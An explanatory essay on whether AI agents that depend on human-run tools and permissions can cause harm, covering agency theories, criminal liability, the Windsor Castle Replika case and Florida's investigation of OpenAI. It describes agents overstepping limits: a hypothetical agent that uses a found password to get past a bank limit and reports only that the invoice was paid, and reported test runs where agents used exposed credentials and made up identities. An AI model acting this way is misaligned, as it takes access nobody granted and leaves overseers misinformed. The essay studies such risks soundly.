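# Can today's AI agents cause real-world harm when they depend on tools, permissions and human-run infrastructure?

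## How a model that writes text comes to act

A language model is a program that, given text, produces more text, one small piece at a time. Most people first met such programs as chatbots: someone typed a question, read the answer, and then acted on it or didn't. Firms such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now also sell AI agents. An AI agent is a language model in a loop. It receives a goal, calls tools such as a web browser or a payment service, reads the results and chooses the next step. (Whether it is an agent in the philosopher's sense is a separate question.)

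Agents write software, send email and buy things. During 2026 some of them also got into computers that nobody had told them to enter, and the best-known victim was the AI platform Hugging Face. Yet every computer, bank account and power supply an agent uses ultimately belongs to somebody else. People disagree about how much protection this dependence gives, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a model's text leads to actions.

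Every agent has a developer that trains the model, a person or firm that runs the agent (the operator), and a user who gives it a task. One firm can fill all three roles.

### From an invoice to a payment

Suppose an office manager tells her company's agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 480 euros. Her instruction goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness builds a prompt containing the instruction, the text of the invoice and a list of tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. Tools that move money are common enough that issuing a refund is one of the first examples in OpenAI's guide for programmers.

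The model then produces text. In OpenAI's programming agent, each pass through the model ends either in a final message to the user or in a request for a tool call (Bolin 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). A tool call is output in a fixed format that another program can read and carry out. Here, the model's only contribution to the payment is a tool call containing the name of the payment tool and four values: payee, account number, amount and reference. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

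Errors can already occur at this point. If the prompt lacks a value that the tool requires, some models ask for it and others guess. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a model that enters New York when a user asks about the weather without naming a city. If a model guessed an account number in the same way, the number would look as valid as a correct one.

Next the harness checks the request against its permissions, the rules a person or firm has set for what each tool may do. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists three settings that users can choose for an action: always allow, needs approval, and block. The company might always allow payments below 500 euros and require the office manager's approval for larger ones.

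The bank will accept the request only if it carries a credential, which is a password, key or token that marks the request as authorised. The harness attaches the credential. For installations that need more security, Anthropic's deployment guide recommends keeping the credential in a separate program outside the agent's environment. That program adds it to outgoing requests, so it never appears in the text the model processes.

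Finally, the bank checks the key, the balance and its own fraud rules, then moves the money or declines. Its reply goes back to the harness, which appends it to the prompt as text and runs the model again. If the payment went through, the model outputs a message that the invoice is paid, and the loop ends. If the bank declined, the model's next output may be another attempt by a different route. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

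| Link | Who owns it | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | User | The user, by not giving the task |
| Model output | Developer | The developer, by training the model to decline such requests or by closing the customer's account |
| Permission check | Operator | The operator, through a blocking rule; the user, if the harness asks for approval |
| Credential | The company, which got it from the bank | Either of them, by cancelling it |
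| Transfer | Bank | The bank, by declining or freezing the payment |
| Return of the reply | Operator | The operator, by stopping the loop |

Real installations do not always fit the table. Anthropic runs some tools itself, including web search and code execution. Its servers can go through several rounds of calls before the operator's software receives any result, and the operator has no check of its own during those rounds. Codex, the OpenAI agent that Bolin describes, confines its own command-line tool to a restricted area of the computer but leaves tools from outside suppliers to enforce their own limits.

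Many outside tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created and later gave to the Linux Foundation. The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), keeps that wording. Both versions leave the design of the approval step to whoever builds the product.

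Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not see what review its customers carried out afterward.

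The same study found that people approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it take every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That may suit programming, where mistakes can often be undone, but if someone intervenes late in a bank transfer, the money may already be gone.

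### The dependence argument

According to the dependence argument, current agents pose little danger of their own because everything they do depends on tools, permissions and infrastructure that people supply and can withdraw. The strongest version of the argument has three parts.

1. **Text is inert until someone or something acts on it.** A model could write a thousand flawless payment requests, and with no harness to read them not a cent would move. In Anthropic's own example of a business trip, Claude without tools can read an expense receipt but cannot file it.
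2. **A person supplied every tool, key and payment method.** This applies even to agents that reach into the physical world. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, warns that agents can hire people through online labour platforms, and he grants that a user must first hand over card details or a login.
3. **People run the computers and can switch them off.** The developer can stop serving the model, the operator can end the program, and the company that owns the servers can cut the connection.

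A human thief can act without outside support and carry on after his employer dismisses him. An agent needs a working model, a harness and usually an access key at every step, and it stops if one of them is missing. If that is right, the remedy for a dangerous agent is fairly ordinary: issuing fewer keys, setting lower limits on them, and keeping someone ready to shut the agent down.

Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, said that "Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it", which Live Science used as the headline of an October 2026 article. By "something" he meant "tasks, credentials, tools or access". He adds that people provide the goals and the means but "agents ultimately decide how they'll get there", and he wants companies to assume that agents will try to go beyond their limits.

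The three claims are largely accurate, but, as Degioanni's addition suggests, people don't necessarily control what happens just because they supplied the means. Text does nothing until someone acts on it, but a reader can act on it without a harness. People supplied every key, but an agent that finds a key issued to a firm's finance director can use it too. And people can switch off a computer only if they know there is a reason to. Everett Lupton, a lawyer in Virginia, told Live Science that no one can follow every action of an advanced agent that makes many decisions in a short time.

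The kind of tool also matters. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of 177,000 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, distinguishes tools that reach a narrow environment, such as a single service, from tools that reach an open one, such as a web browser. An operator who gives an agent a payment tool with a limit of 500 euros knows the most that a single call can cost. If the operator provides a browser instead, they have still supplied the means to act, but they can't list everything the agent could do with it.

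### Granted and acquired access

An agent can have two kinds of access. **Granted access** covers the tools, credentials, money and accounts that a person deliberately gave it. **Acquired access** covers credentials, accounts, money or computers that the agent obtained without anyone giving them to it.

In the invoice example, suppose the bank declines the payment because the agent's key has reached its daily limit. The refusal returns to the model as text. The model's next output is a search of the company's shared folder, where a file contains the finance director's banking password, and its following output is a login with that password. The company granted the agent the tools for each of these steps, but the agent acquired the password on its own. It could reach the password because the director carelessly left it in the folder and the company carelessly gave the agent access to the folder,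 but neither gave the agent permission to use it.

The people who build these systems know about this risk. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that even read-only access to a folder of program code can expose credentials. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by an American law firm, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents got past access controls with exposed credentials they had found. Live Science reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents take unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious cases, an agent made up false identities. Those were cybersecurity tests, and mistakes in the set-up had made some of the tasks difficult or impossible to finish as intended, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an office agent paying invoices would take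 such actions. The tests do show that agents can acquire access in practice.

An agent that lacks a key can also stop and ask for one. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, requests for missing credentials, tokens or access made up 12% of the agent's reasons for stopping on its own.

Some cases fall across the line. If an agent uses a company card to open an account with a new online service, the money is granted and the account is acquired, unless someone told it to open one. Four questions keep such cases apart:

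- **What did people grant?** This includes broad tools whose reach nobody worked out beforehand.
- **What did the agent acquire?** If the answer is nothing, the operator could have prevented the harm by granting less.
- **Whose cooperation did it need?** Cooperation can be unwitting. The bank that accepts the director's password is cooperating, and so is a person who does a paid errand without knowing what it is for.
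- **What stopped it?** The answer may be a refusal by the model, a permission rule, an alert employee, the victim, or nothing at all.

In the case of the director's password, the company gave the agent a folder, a browser and a payment tool, and the agent acquired the password. The bank accepted the payment because the password was correct, and possibly nothing stopped the agent until someone read the bank statement. The agent might report only that the invoice was paid, which would be true. For this reason, Degioanni argues that oversight should rely on records the agent cannot alter rather than on the agent's own report.

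### Guilty acts, guilty minds and civil claims

The four questions establish what happened. Whether anyone committed a crime depends on two further elements, which the prosecution must normally prove together.

The first is the guilty act (*actus reus*), the conduct that the law prohibits, such as taking someone's property or entering a computer without authority. Krook explains that under English law, a person who encourages or assists a crime can also be tried as if they had committed it. The conduct must be that of someone the law recognises as able to act, and the law currently treats an AI system as software or property. When the agent logs in with the director's password, a court therefore has to look for a human being or company whose conduct amounts to the intrusion. A person can also commit a crime through an innocent agent, someone who carries out the act without a guilty mind.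 The law then treats the person who used the innocent agent as the one who committed the crime.

The second element, the guilty mind (*mens rea*), comes in grades. Intention is the highest, as when the office manager wants the agent to break into the account. Knowledge means she is aware that it will do so, whether or not she wants it to. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, as she would if she had seen the agent use other people's passwords before and let it run anyway. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, and it is enough for only a limited number of crimes. A few offences impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Krook worries that a harm can involve no grade of guilty mind. The user and the developer did not intend it, and the law does not recognise the agent as having a mind, so no person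 meets the conditions for blame. This is called a responsibility gap.

In a civil case, the injured party sues, usually for money, and generally needs to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, whereas in a criminal case the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and can send the offender to prison. Carelessness is often enough for civil liability. The same facts can lead to both kinds of case, and so can the same statute. Dickinson Wright explains that the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation and also lets victims sue if they have lost at least 5,000 dollars. If the agent guesses an account number and sends 480 euros to a stranger, probably no one on the company's side has committed a crime, but the company may try to recover the money from the stranger, the bank, the firm that sold it the agent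 or the developer of the model.

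## Is a system that only emits text an agent?

A supporter of the dependence argument might go further and say that a language model doesn't act at all. It emits text, people and programs do the rest, and "agent" is just what firms call the product. Whether that is right depends on the definition of an agent, and researchers disagree widely about it. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define agency broadly as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, wants to call a system an agent only if things can be "up to" it.

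The definitions are easier to compare if the model stays the same and only its surroundings change. Suppose the office manager's company paid an invoice late and the supplier added a fee.

- **Completing a text.** The model receives the first half of a letter to the supplier and produces the second half.
- **Chatting.** The office manager asks how to get the fee waived and reads the answer.
- **Working in a loop with a browser.** She tells the agent to get the fee waived. The harness carries out its tool calls, so it can open the supplier's website, fill in a complaint form and read the reply.

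### The older dispute over tools and agents

In a 2012 essay on the risks of advanced AI, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. A tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, while an agent also takes the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays a route that the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky thought people worried about AI had neglected the option of building only tools.

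Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the option would not last. A person who has to approve every step slows a system down, so its owners have a commercial reason to remove that person. He also argued that a system that can choose its own next step, such as what to look up or compute, will become more capable than one that cannot. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one, which fits his prediction.

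Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents only by the last step, carrying out the action, and with a language model the harness performs that step. The office manager's model is a tool when she chats with it and part of an agent when someone connects the browser. His distinction therefore classifies installations of a model, and it leaves open whether anything about the model itself makes it an agent or prevents it from being one.

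### Role-play and self-maintenance

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. Before the user's first words, the harness inserts hidden text that introduces a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model then produces what that character would plausibly say. They distinguish the character from the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure that picks one word after another. They argue that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own, though the character can appear to have them. A chatbot does act, in their view, but not "for itself".

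They support this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which shows that it never settled on one at the start. They concede in a footnote that a hidden note recording the object would solve the problem. Many agents now keep written plans and notes, so the example applies less to the browser loop than to a simple chat.

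Shanahan and colleagues' account is also limited to base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had the further training that turns them into commercial assistants. They say the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after that training.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, start from biology instead. They take the common core of many definitions to be "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms", and they require three things of such a system:

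- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** Things can go well or badly for it by standards that come from its own upkeep.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of what passes between it and its surroundings, and it regulates that exchange by its own standards.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar satisfies all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to survive, and it moves itself. A hospital patient in a nurse's care also gets what he needs, but the nurse is the one acting.

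ChatGPT fails on individuality because people maintain it. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the model, the text passing through it or the hardware underneath. It fails on normativity because its developers set its training objective and nothing is at stake for it if an answer is wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros allow some progress only on asymmetry. A model with memory, planning and tools produces text that shapes its own later input, so it is less purely reactive than a bare chatbot. It still fails the other two conditions, so it does not qualify as an agent.

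The individuality condition and the dependence argument both draw on the fact that these systems cannot run without people. Whether that fact rules out agency depends on one's theory of mind. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that anyone who sees thinking as processing information about the world will find it hard to deny that ChatGPT is an agent. Their own conclusion follows from embodied theories, which tie minds to living bodies and habits.

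Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that people should not treat agents built on language models as normal agents with steady goals, because even with memory and tools they inherit the models' made-up facts and unpredictability. That is a good reason not to rely on one, but less useful for judging whether one can do damage, since an unreliable agent with a payment tool may be more harmful than a reliable one.

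### Prediction, and learning from consequences

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a much easier test. A system counts as an agent for practical purposes if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts accordingly, an approach called the intentional stance. With a chess program, for instance, assuming that it "wants" to win is a better guide to its next move than studying the circuits. Likewise, an observer who assumes that the browser agent wants a waiver will expect it to try the supplier's chat window if the complaint form fails.

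The obvious objection is that this would make a thermostat an agent too, since it can be described as wanting the room at 20 degrees. Dennett's own standard seems to have become stricter. According to *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, he suggested late in his career that a genuine mind needs parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency. That would bring his view closer to Barandiaran and Almendros's.

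Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, define a language agent as a program that repeatedly calls a language model for different mental tasks and pursues a goal stored in plain language. They argue that this design lets us predict the program's behaviour as we predict a person's, from its beliefs and desires. Under this definition, the agent is the whole system of model, stored goal and loop, so a model that only completes a letter is not a language agent because it has no stored goal.

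In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks at how a system learned to do what it does. In supervised learning, the training process supplies the correct output for each input, and the system's outputs don't affect which inputs come next. AlexNet, which sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned this way. In reinforcement learning, the system gets only a reward, and its outputs change the situations it meets later. A program learning a video game must discover that a move that earns no points now can lead to points later.

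One method for this, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each move it corrects the estimate by an error term:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose a move earns no points, has an estimated value of 2, and leads to a screen where the best move has an estimated value of 10. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate for the first move goes up. Over many rounds, a reward raises the estimates for the earlier moves that led to it. Butlin calls this behaviour instrumental, because the system produces outputs for what they make possible later. He argues that this is why reinforcement learners are agents, in a minimal sense, and supervised learners are not.

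A language model that has only learned to predict the next word resembles AlexNet, since the training text always contains the correct answer. But developers now add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people rate highly or chains of reasoning that succeed. If the reward depends on finishing a long task, the model can learn to take early steps for the sake of later ones, which is what Butlin requires. A reward for a single chat reply is a less clear case. By his test, then, one model can count as an agent while another in the same harness does not, and connecting a browser after training doesn't change the result.

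### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, if its actions had different effects. Researchers can check this by experiment. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

In the paper's worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ice is slippery, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, 0.30. If the experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two chances swap. A mouse that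 has had time to learn this will switch to the left, and that switch is the evidence of agency.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent, because engineers who knew about the rewiring would have designed a different thermostat. Similarly, for most reinforcement learning systems, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which no longer adapts once training ends. Butlin would call the finished system an agent.

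Language models are a harder case because, although their parameters are also normally frozen after training, their prompts can contain new information. Kenton and colleagues count humans as clear cases of agents partly because one can simply tell them that their actions now have different effects. One can tell a language model the same thing. Suppose the supplier's website displays a notice that the "Submit" button now cancels the customer's account. The notice enters the prompt as text, and a competent browser agent would probably stop using the button.

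Whether the browser agent's policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. If it means the complete rule that maps every possible prompt to an output, the policy is the same and has only received a different prompt. If it means the agent's way of handling this task, the policy has changed. This narrower meaning seems more useful to the office manager, who cares about what happens to her account. Under it, the browser agent passes the test, at least for changes it can read about. A chat model receives information about consequences only if the user types it in, and a model completing a letter receives none.

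*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the original method for a related reason. The method can find an agent in one diagram of a system but not in another, even though both describe essentially the same causes and effects. The paper proposes replacing it with a continuous measure of how goal-directed a system is.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also treat agency as a matter of degree. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination: *underspecification* (how far it can reach a goal without being told how), *directness of impact* (how far its actions affect the world without a human in between), *goal-directedness* and *long-term planning*. A search engine leaves a person to choose and read the papers for a literature review, so it has less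 agency than a system that takes only the topic and compiles the review. A factory robot may work for days without supervision and still have no agency in their sense, because it does only what its makers intended within the factory.

Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. The office manager specified only the result she wants, so she has not decided which pages the agent will open or what it will enter there.

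*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, the ability to perceive and affect an environment, depends on how much control the system has over the environment and whether that environment is simulated, mediated (the system affects reality only through people) or physical.

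| Degree of control | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

On the efficacy matrix, ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, scores 2 because its answers can influence what people think and decide. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, scores 1 for its complete mastery of a simulated board. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3, and a self-driving Waymo car scores 4. The matrix also allows a 4 for comprehensive control over a mediated environment, so a system that could act only through people might in principle have as much efficacy as the car.

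The matrix fits software agents less well. A bank transfer that no person reviews is not mediated in the sense defined, but it doesn't move a physical object either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in the mediated environment and note that it can also affect the world more directly by calling other programs. They present the scores as rough guides that need adjusting to the use. Both language models are now long out of date.

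### One model in three settings

Most of these authors did not judge all three versions of the office manager's model, so the table applies their definitions to her case.

| Definition | Completing a text | Chatting | Loop with a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: carries out the action it selects | No | No | Yes |
| Shanahan and colleagues: acts for itself | No | No, though a character may appear to | No, but the difference matters less |
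| Barandiaran and Almendros: maintains itself and acts by its own norms | No | No | No, though it is less reactive |
| Dennett: beliefs and desires predict its behaviour | Rarely useful | Often useful | Very useful |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini: pursues a stored goal through repeated model calls | No | No, in a simple chat | Yes, if the harness stores the goal |
| Butlin: learned to produce outputs for their later effects | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training |
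| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt if its actions had different effects | No | Only if the user reports the effects | Yes, if a change of prompt can change the policy |
| Chan and colleagues: four characteristics, by degree | Low | Somewhat higher | Much higher |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: efficacy | 0 if nobody reads it | About 2 | About 3 |

Tools change whether a system counts as an agent when the definition concerns what the system does or brings about. They make no difference to Butlin's test, which concerns the system's history, and they cannot meet Barandiaran and Almendros's requirement that an agent be a certain kind of being. Much of the disagreement is also about what counts as "the system." Shanahan and colleagues deny agency to the simulator, whereas Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute it to a larger program that includes the model, so both could be right about the office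 manager's agent.

*Agency from a causal perspective* points out that a language model has far less influence if only its developers use it than if millions of people do. So under definitions that measure effects, a chatbot can also gain agency when more people use it, even if its software doesn't change.

### Acts done in words

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that words are often actions, contrary to what the phrase "only emits text" suggests. A person who says "I promise to pay" has made a promise, and people also give orders and make threats by speaking. An order normally requires authority over the listener, while a promise can be insincere and still be a promise.

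It is debatable whether a chatbot can meet such conditions. If it has no intentions, its promise seems closer to a line in a play than to an insincere promise. But a threat can still frighten its reader, who has to decide how to respond even if it is unclear whether the chatbot has intentions. Shanahan and colleagues recount that in February 2023, users reported that the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine had threatened one of them with blackmail.

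Orders have become more powerful now that machines accept them in ordinary language. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a model that can chat can also command, including other models and even itself. In the browser loop, the output that requests a click is in effect an instruction to another program, the harness, which carries it out without checking for any intent behind it.

### Agency, harm and blame

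Whether a system is an agent, whether it can cause harm, and whether anyone can blame it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Something can cause harm without being an agent, as floods and faulty brakes do. The writers who deny that language models are agents accept this point. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that people who dismiss the models overlook their real capacity and therefore their risk to society. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that deceives a user into sending money to a real bank account, and note that learning the chatbot was only playing a role would be little consolation.

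Agency still affects how a system might cause harm. A system that adapts to obstacles may find another route when a permission rule blocks the first one. Ordinary malfunctions, such as faulty brakes, don't adapt in this way, so an operator who plans only for them will be unprepared. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) therefore proposes measuring and controlling agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence.

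A "no" settles somewhat more about blame. If the office manager's system is not an agent in any sense, it makes little sense to blame the system itself. But she, the operator or the developer may still be to blame, just as a garage may be to blame for fitting faulty brakes.

Even if a system that only emits text is an agent, it is not necessarily blameworthy. A bacterium is an agent under Barandiaran and Almendros's demanding definition, and a program that plays video games is an agent under Butlin's, yet nobody thinks either deserves punishment. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems and then asks separately whether such an agent can be morally responsible. Blame seems to require something more, such as understanding what one is doing and why it is wrong.

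Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the human decisions and labour behind these systems, and worry that talking about it lets people escape responsibility. Chan and colleagues share this worry but defend talking about AI agency, because they argue that people who deny a system can have any agency will not notice when they are handing over control to it. They insist that calling a system an agent shifts no moral responsibility from humans to the system. That is right as a claim about what follows from a definition, but companies may still blame the agent.

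### The agent in agency law

In agency law, by contrast, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, as an attorney does for a client. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that this law covers matters such as the scope of the agent's authority, the duty of loyalty, what the agent must disclose, and when the agent may delegate to others. Economists study a similar relationship, in which the principal cannot fully observe the agent and the two may have different interests. Chan and colleagues apply that model to people who delegate tasks to software.

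A bacterium can be an agent in the philosopher's sense, but it has no principal. The office manager's software clearly works on her company's behalf, but that alone doesn't make it a legal agent, and the law still treats it as only software or property. The two meanings also differ on who is responsible when something goes wrong. Calling someone an agent in the philosopher's sense is usually a first step toward holding that person responsible, whereas agency law often makes the principal answer for what the agent did. If the software accepts half the late fee in the company's name, the supplier will want to know whether the company has to pay, while a philosopher might ask whether the software really agreed to anything.

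## Two criminal cases in which a chatbot supplied only words

A chatbot without tools can contribute to a crime only if a person reads its output and then acts. In England, a man discussed a plan to kill the Queen with an AI companion before he went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow. In Florida, prosecutors are investigating OpenAI because the man accused of a university shooting had asked ChatGPT questions beforehand.

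### The Windsor Castle case

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen, and he dropped the weapon when the officer told him to. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes in detail what Chail wrote to a chatbot in the weeks before he entered the grounds.

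On 2 December Chail had joined Replika, an app in which users create an artificial companion, and he named his companion Sarai. On 5 December he wrote that he was an assassin and asked whether Sarai still loved him. According to The Journal, an Irish news site, the prosecutor read the chatbot's replies, "I'm impressed" and "Absolutely I do," aloud in court. On 11 December the chatbot asked what would happen once he achieved his purpose. He answered that he would probably die. It replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live.

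On 17 December Chail wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai assured him that was all right. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot replied that it would never let that happen, but also agreed that they would be united in death. These replies are roughly what one would expect from a model playing a devoted partner, though they make little sense as advice.

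The plan was much older than the conversations. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. Some of his job applications that spring, including one to the Ministry of Defence Police, were attempts to get close to the royal family. He searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" in September and bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. These dates make it hard to accept the claim, which the technology news site Gizmodo attributed to prosecutors, that he had not decided to act until he shared his thoughts with Sarai.

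Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the chatbot might still have had some influence. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought that loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts had made him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive replies might have reinforced what Chail already intended. Chail told Brown that the "angels" he experienced, which he said included Sarai, had encouraged him but never told him to kill the Queen. He also said that joining Sarai in the afterlife had been a considerable motive.

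Hilliard did not find that the chatbot caused the offences. He accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and that his belief that he was communicating with an angel through the app was a delusion. But the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness, so Chail still bore significant responsibility. On the main charge, Hilliard arrived at six years and eight months, then took off 14 months for Chail's mental disorder and a third of the remainder for his guilty plea, which left 44 months. He made no separate deduction for Sarai's influence. The three sentences together came to nine years in custody, with five more on licence, and Chail was to remain in Broadmoor until he had received the treatment he needed.

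The chatbot may also have helped to end the attack. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered a reply from Sarai earlier in the month saying that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this explanation. If Sarai's reassurance counts as a cause of his going to Windsor, there is just as much reason to count this earlier reply as a cause of his stopping.

### When encouragement is a crime

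In English law, very slight encouragement can make someone a party to a crime. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the prosecution argued that a man had either killed his wife or arranged for someone else to do it. The trial judge told the jury that if a killer told the husband his plan beforehand, a pat on the back or a nod in response would be enough encouragement. The Court of Appeal upheld the husband's conviction. Prosecutors also don't have to show that the encouragement made any difference, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *R v Jogee* (2016).

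Prosecutors have to prove what the person who gave the encouragement knew and intended. Suppose a human friend had read Chail's messages, understood that he meant them, and told him on 22 December that going early would be all right. If the friend meant to encourage him, a jury could convict the friend as an accessory, who would face the same maximum sentence as Chail.

The rule does not apply to Sarai, because a court cannot try software. Prosecutors could look for a person at the company behind Replika instead, but that person would be an accessory only if they knew what Chail was planning and meant to encourage it. Designing a companion to be agreeable to everyone may be careless, but that is not enough. Nothing in Hilliard's remarks suggests that anyone at the company had that knowledge or intent.

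### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. A student, Phoenix Ikner, faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. As of April 2026, his trial was due to begin that fall.

Records of Ikner's ChatGPT account became public the same month. According to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*, they contain questions sent in the hours before the attack about suicide, when the student union was busiest, how the country would react to a shooting there, and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. Florida alleges that ChatGPT also answered questions about a handgun and ammunition. The state took many of its details from a lawsuit by a victim's widow, and they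 remain allegations.

On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI (Schneider, 2026, *Florida's attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*). Under a Florida rule similar to the English one, prosecutors can charge as a principal anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime (Fox Business, *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect*). Uthmeier said that if a person had been at the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder." His office has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of violence and its policies on reporting possible crimes.

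Uthmeier's comparison leaves out intent. Florida's standard jury instructions require that a helper consciously intended the crime, so a librarian who answered the same questions without suspecting anything would not be guilty of murder. Uthmeier also said that investigators would ask who at OpenAI "should have done more," but that is a question about negligence, which would not be enough to convict someone of helping with a murder.

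OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity." She added that after the shooting OpenAI had identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and passed the information to the police on its own initiative.

### Florida's civil suit

On 1 June 2026 Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) covers much more than the shooting, including suicides, bad medical advice and the collection of children's data. None of its ten counts charges OpenAI with a crime or requires Florida to prove that OpenAI wanted anyone harmed.

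| Count | Claim | Fault alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive trade practices | OpenAI knew or should have known |
| 4 | Unfair practices, through collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent | OpenAI knew that such children used ChatGPT |
| 5 | Negligence | Lack of reasonable care |
| 6 | Gross negligence | Conscious disregard for people's lives and safety |
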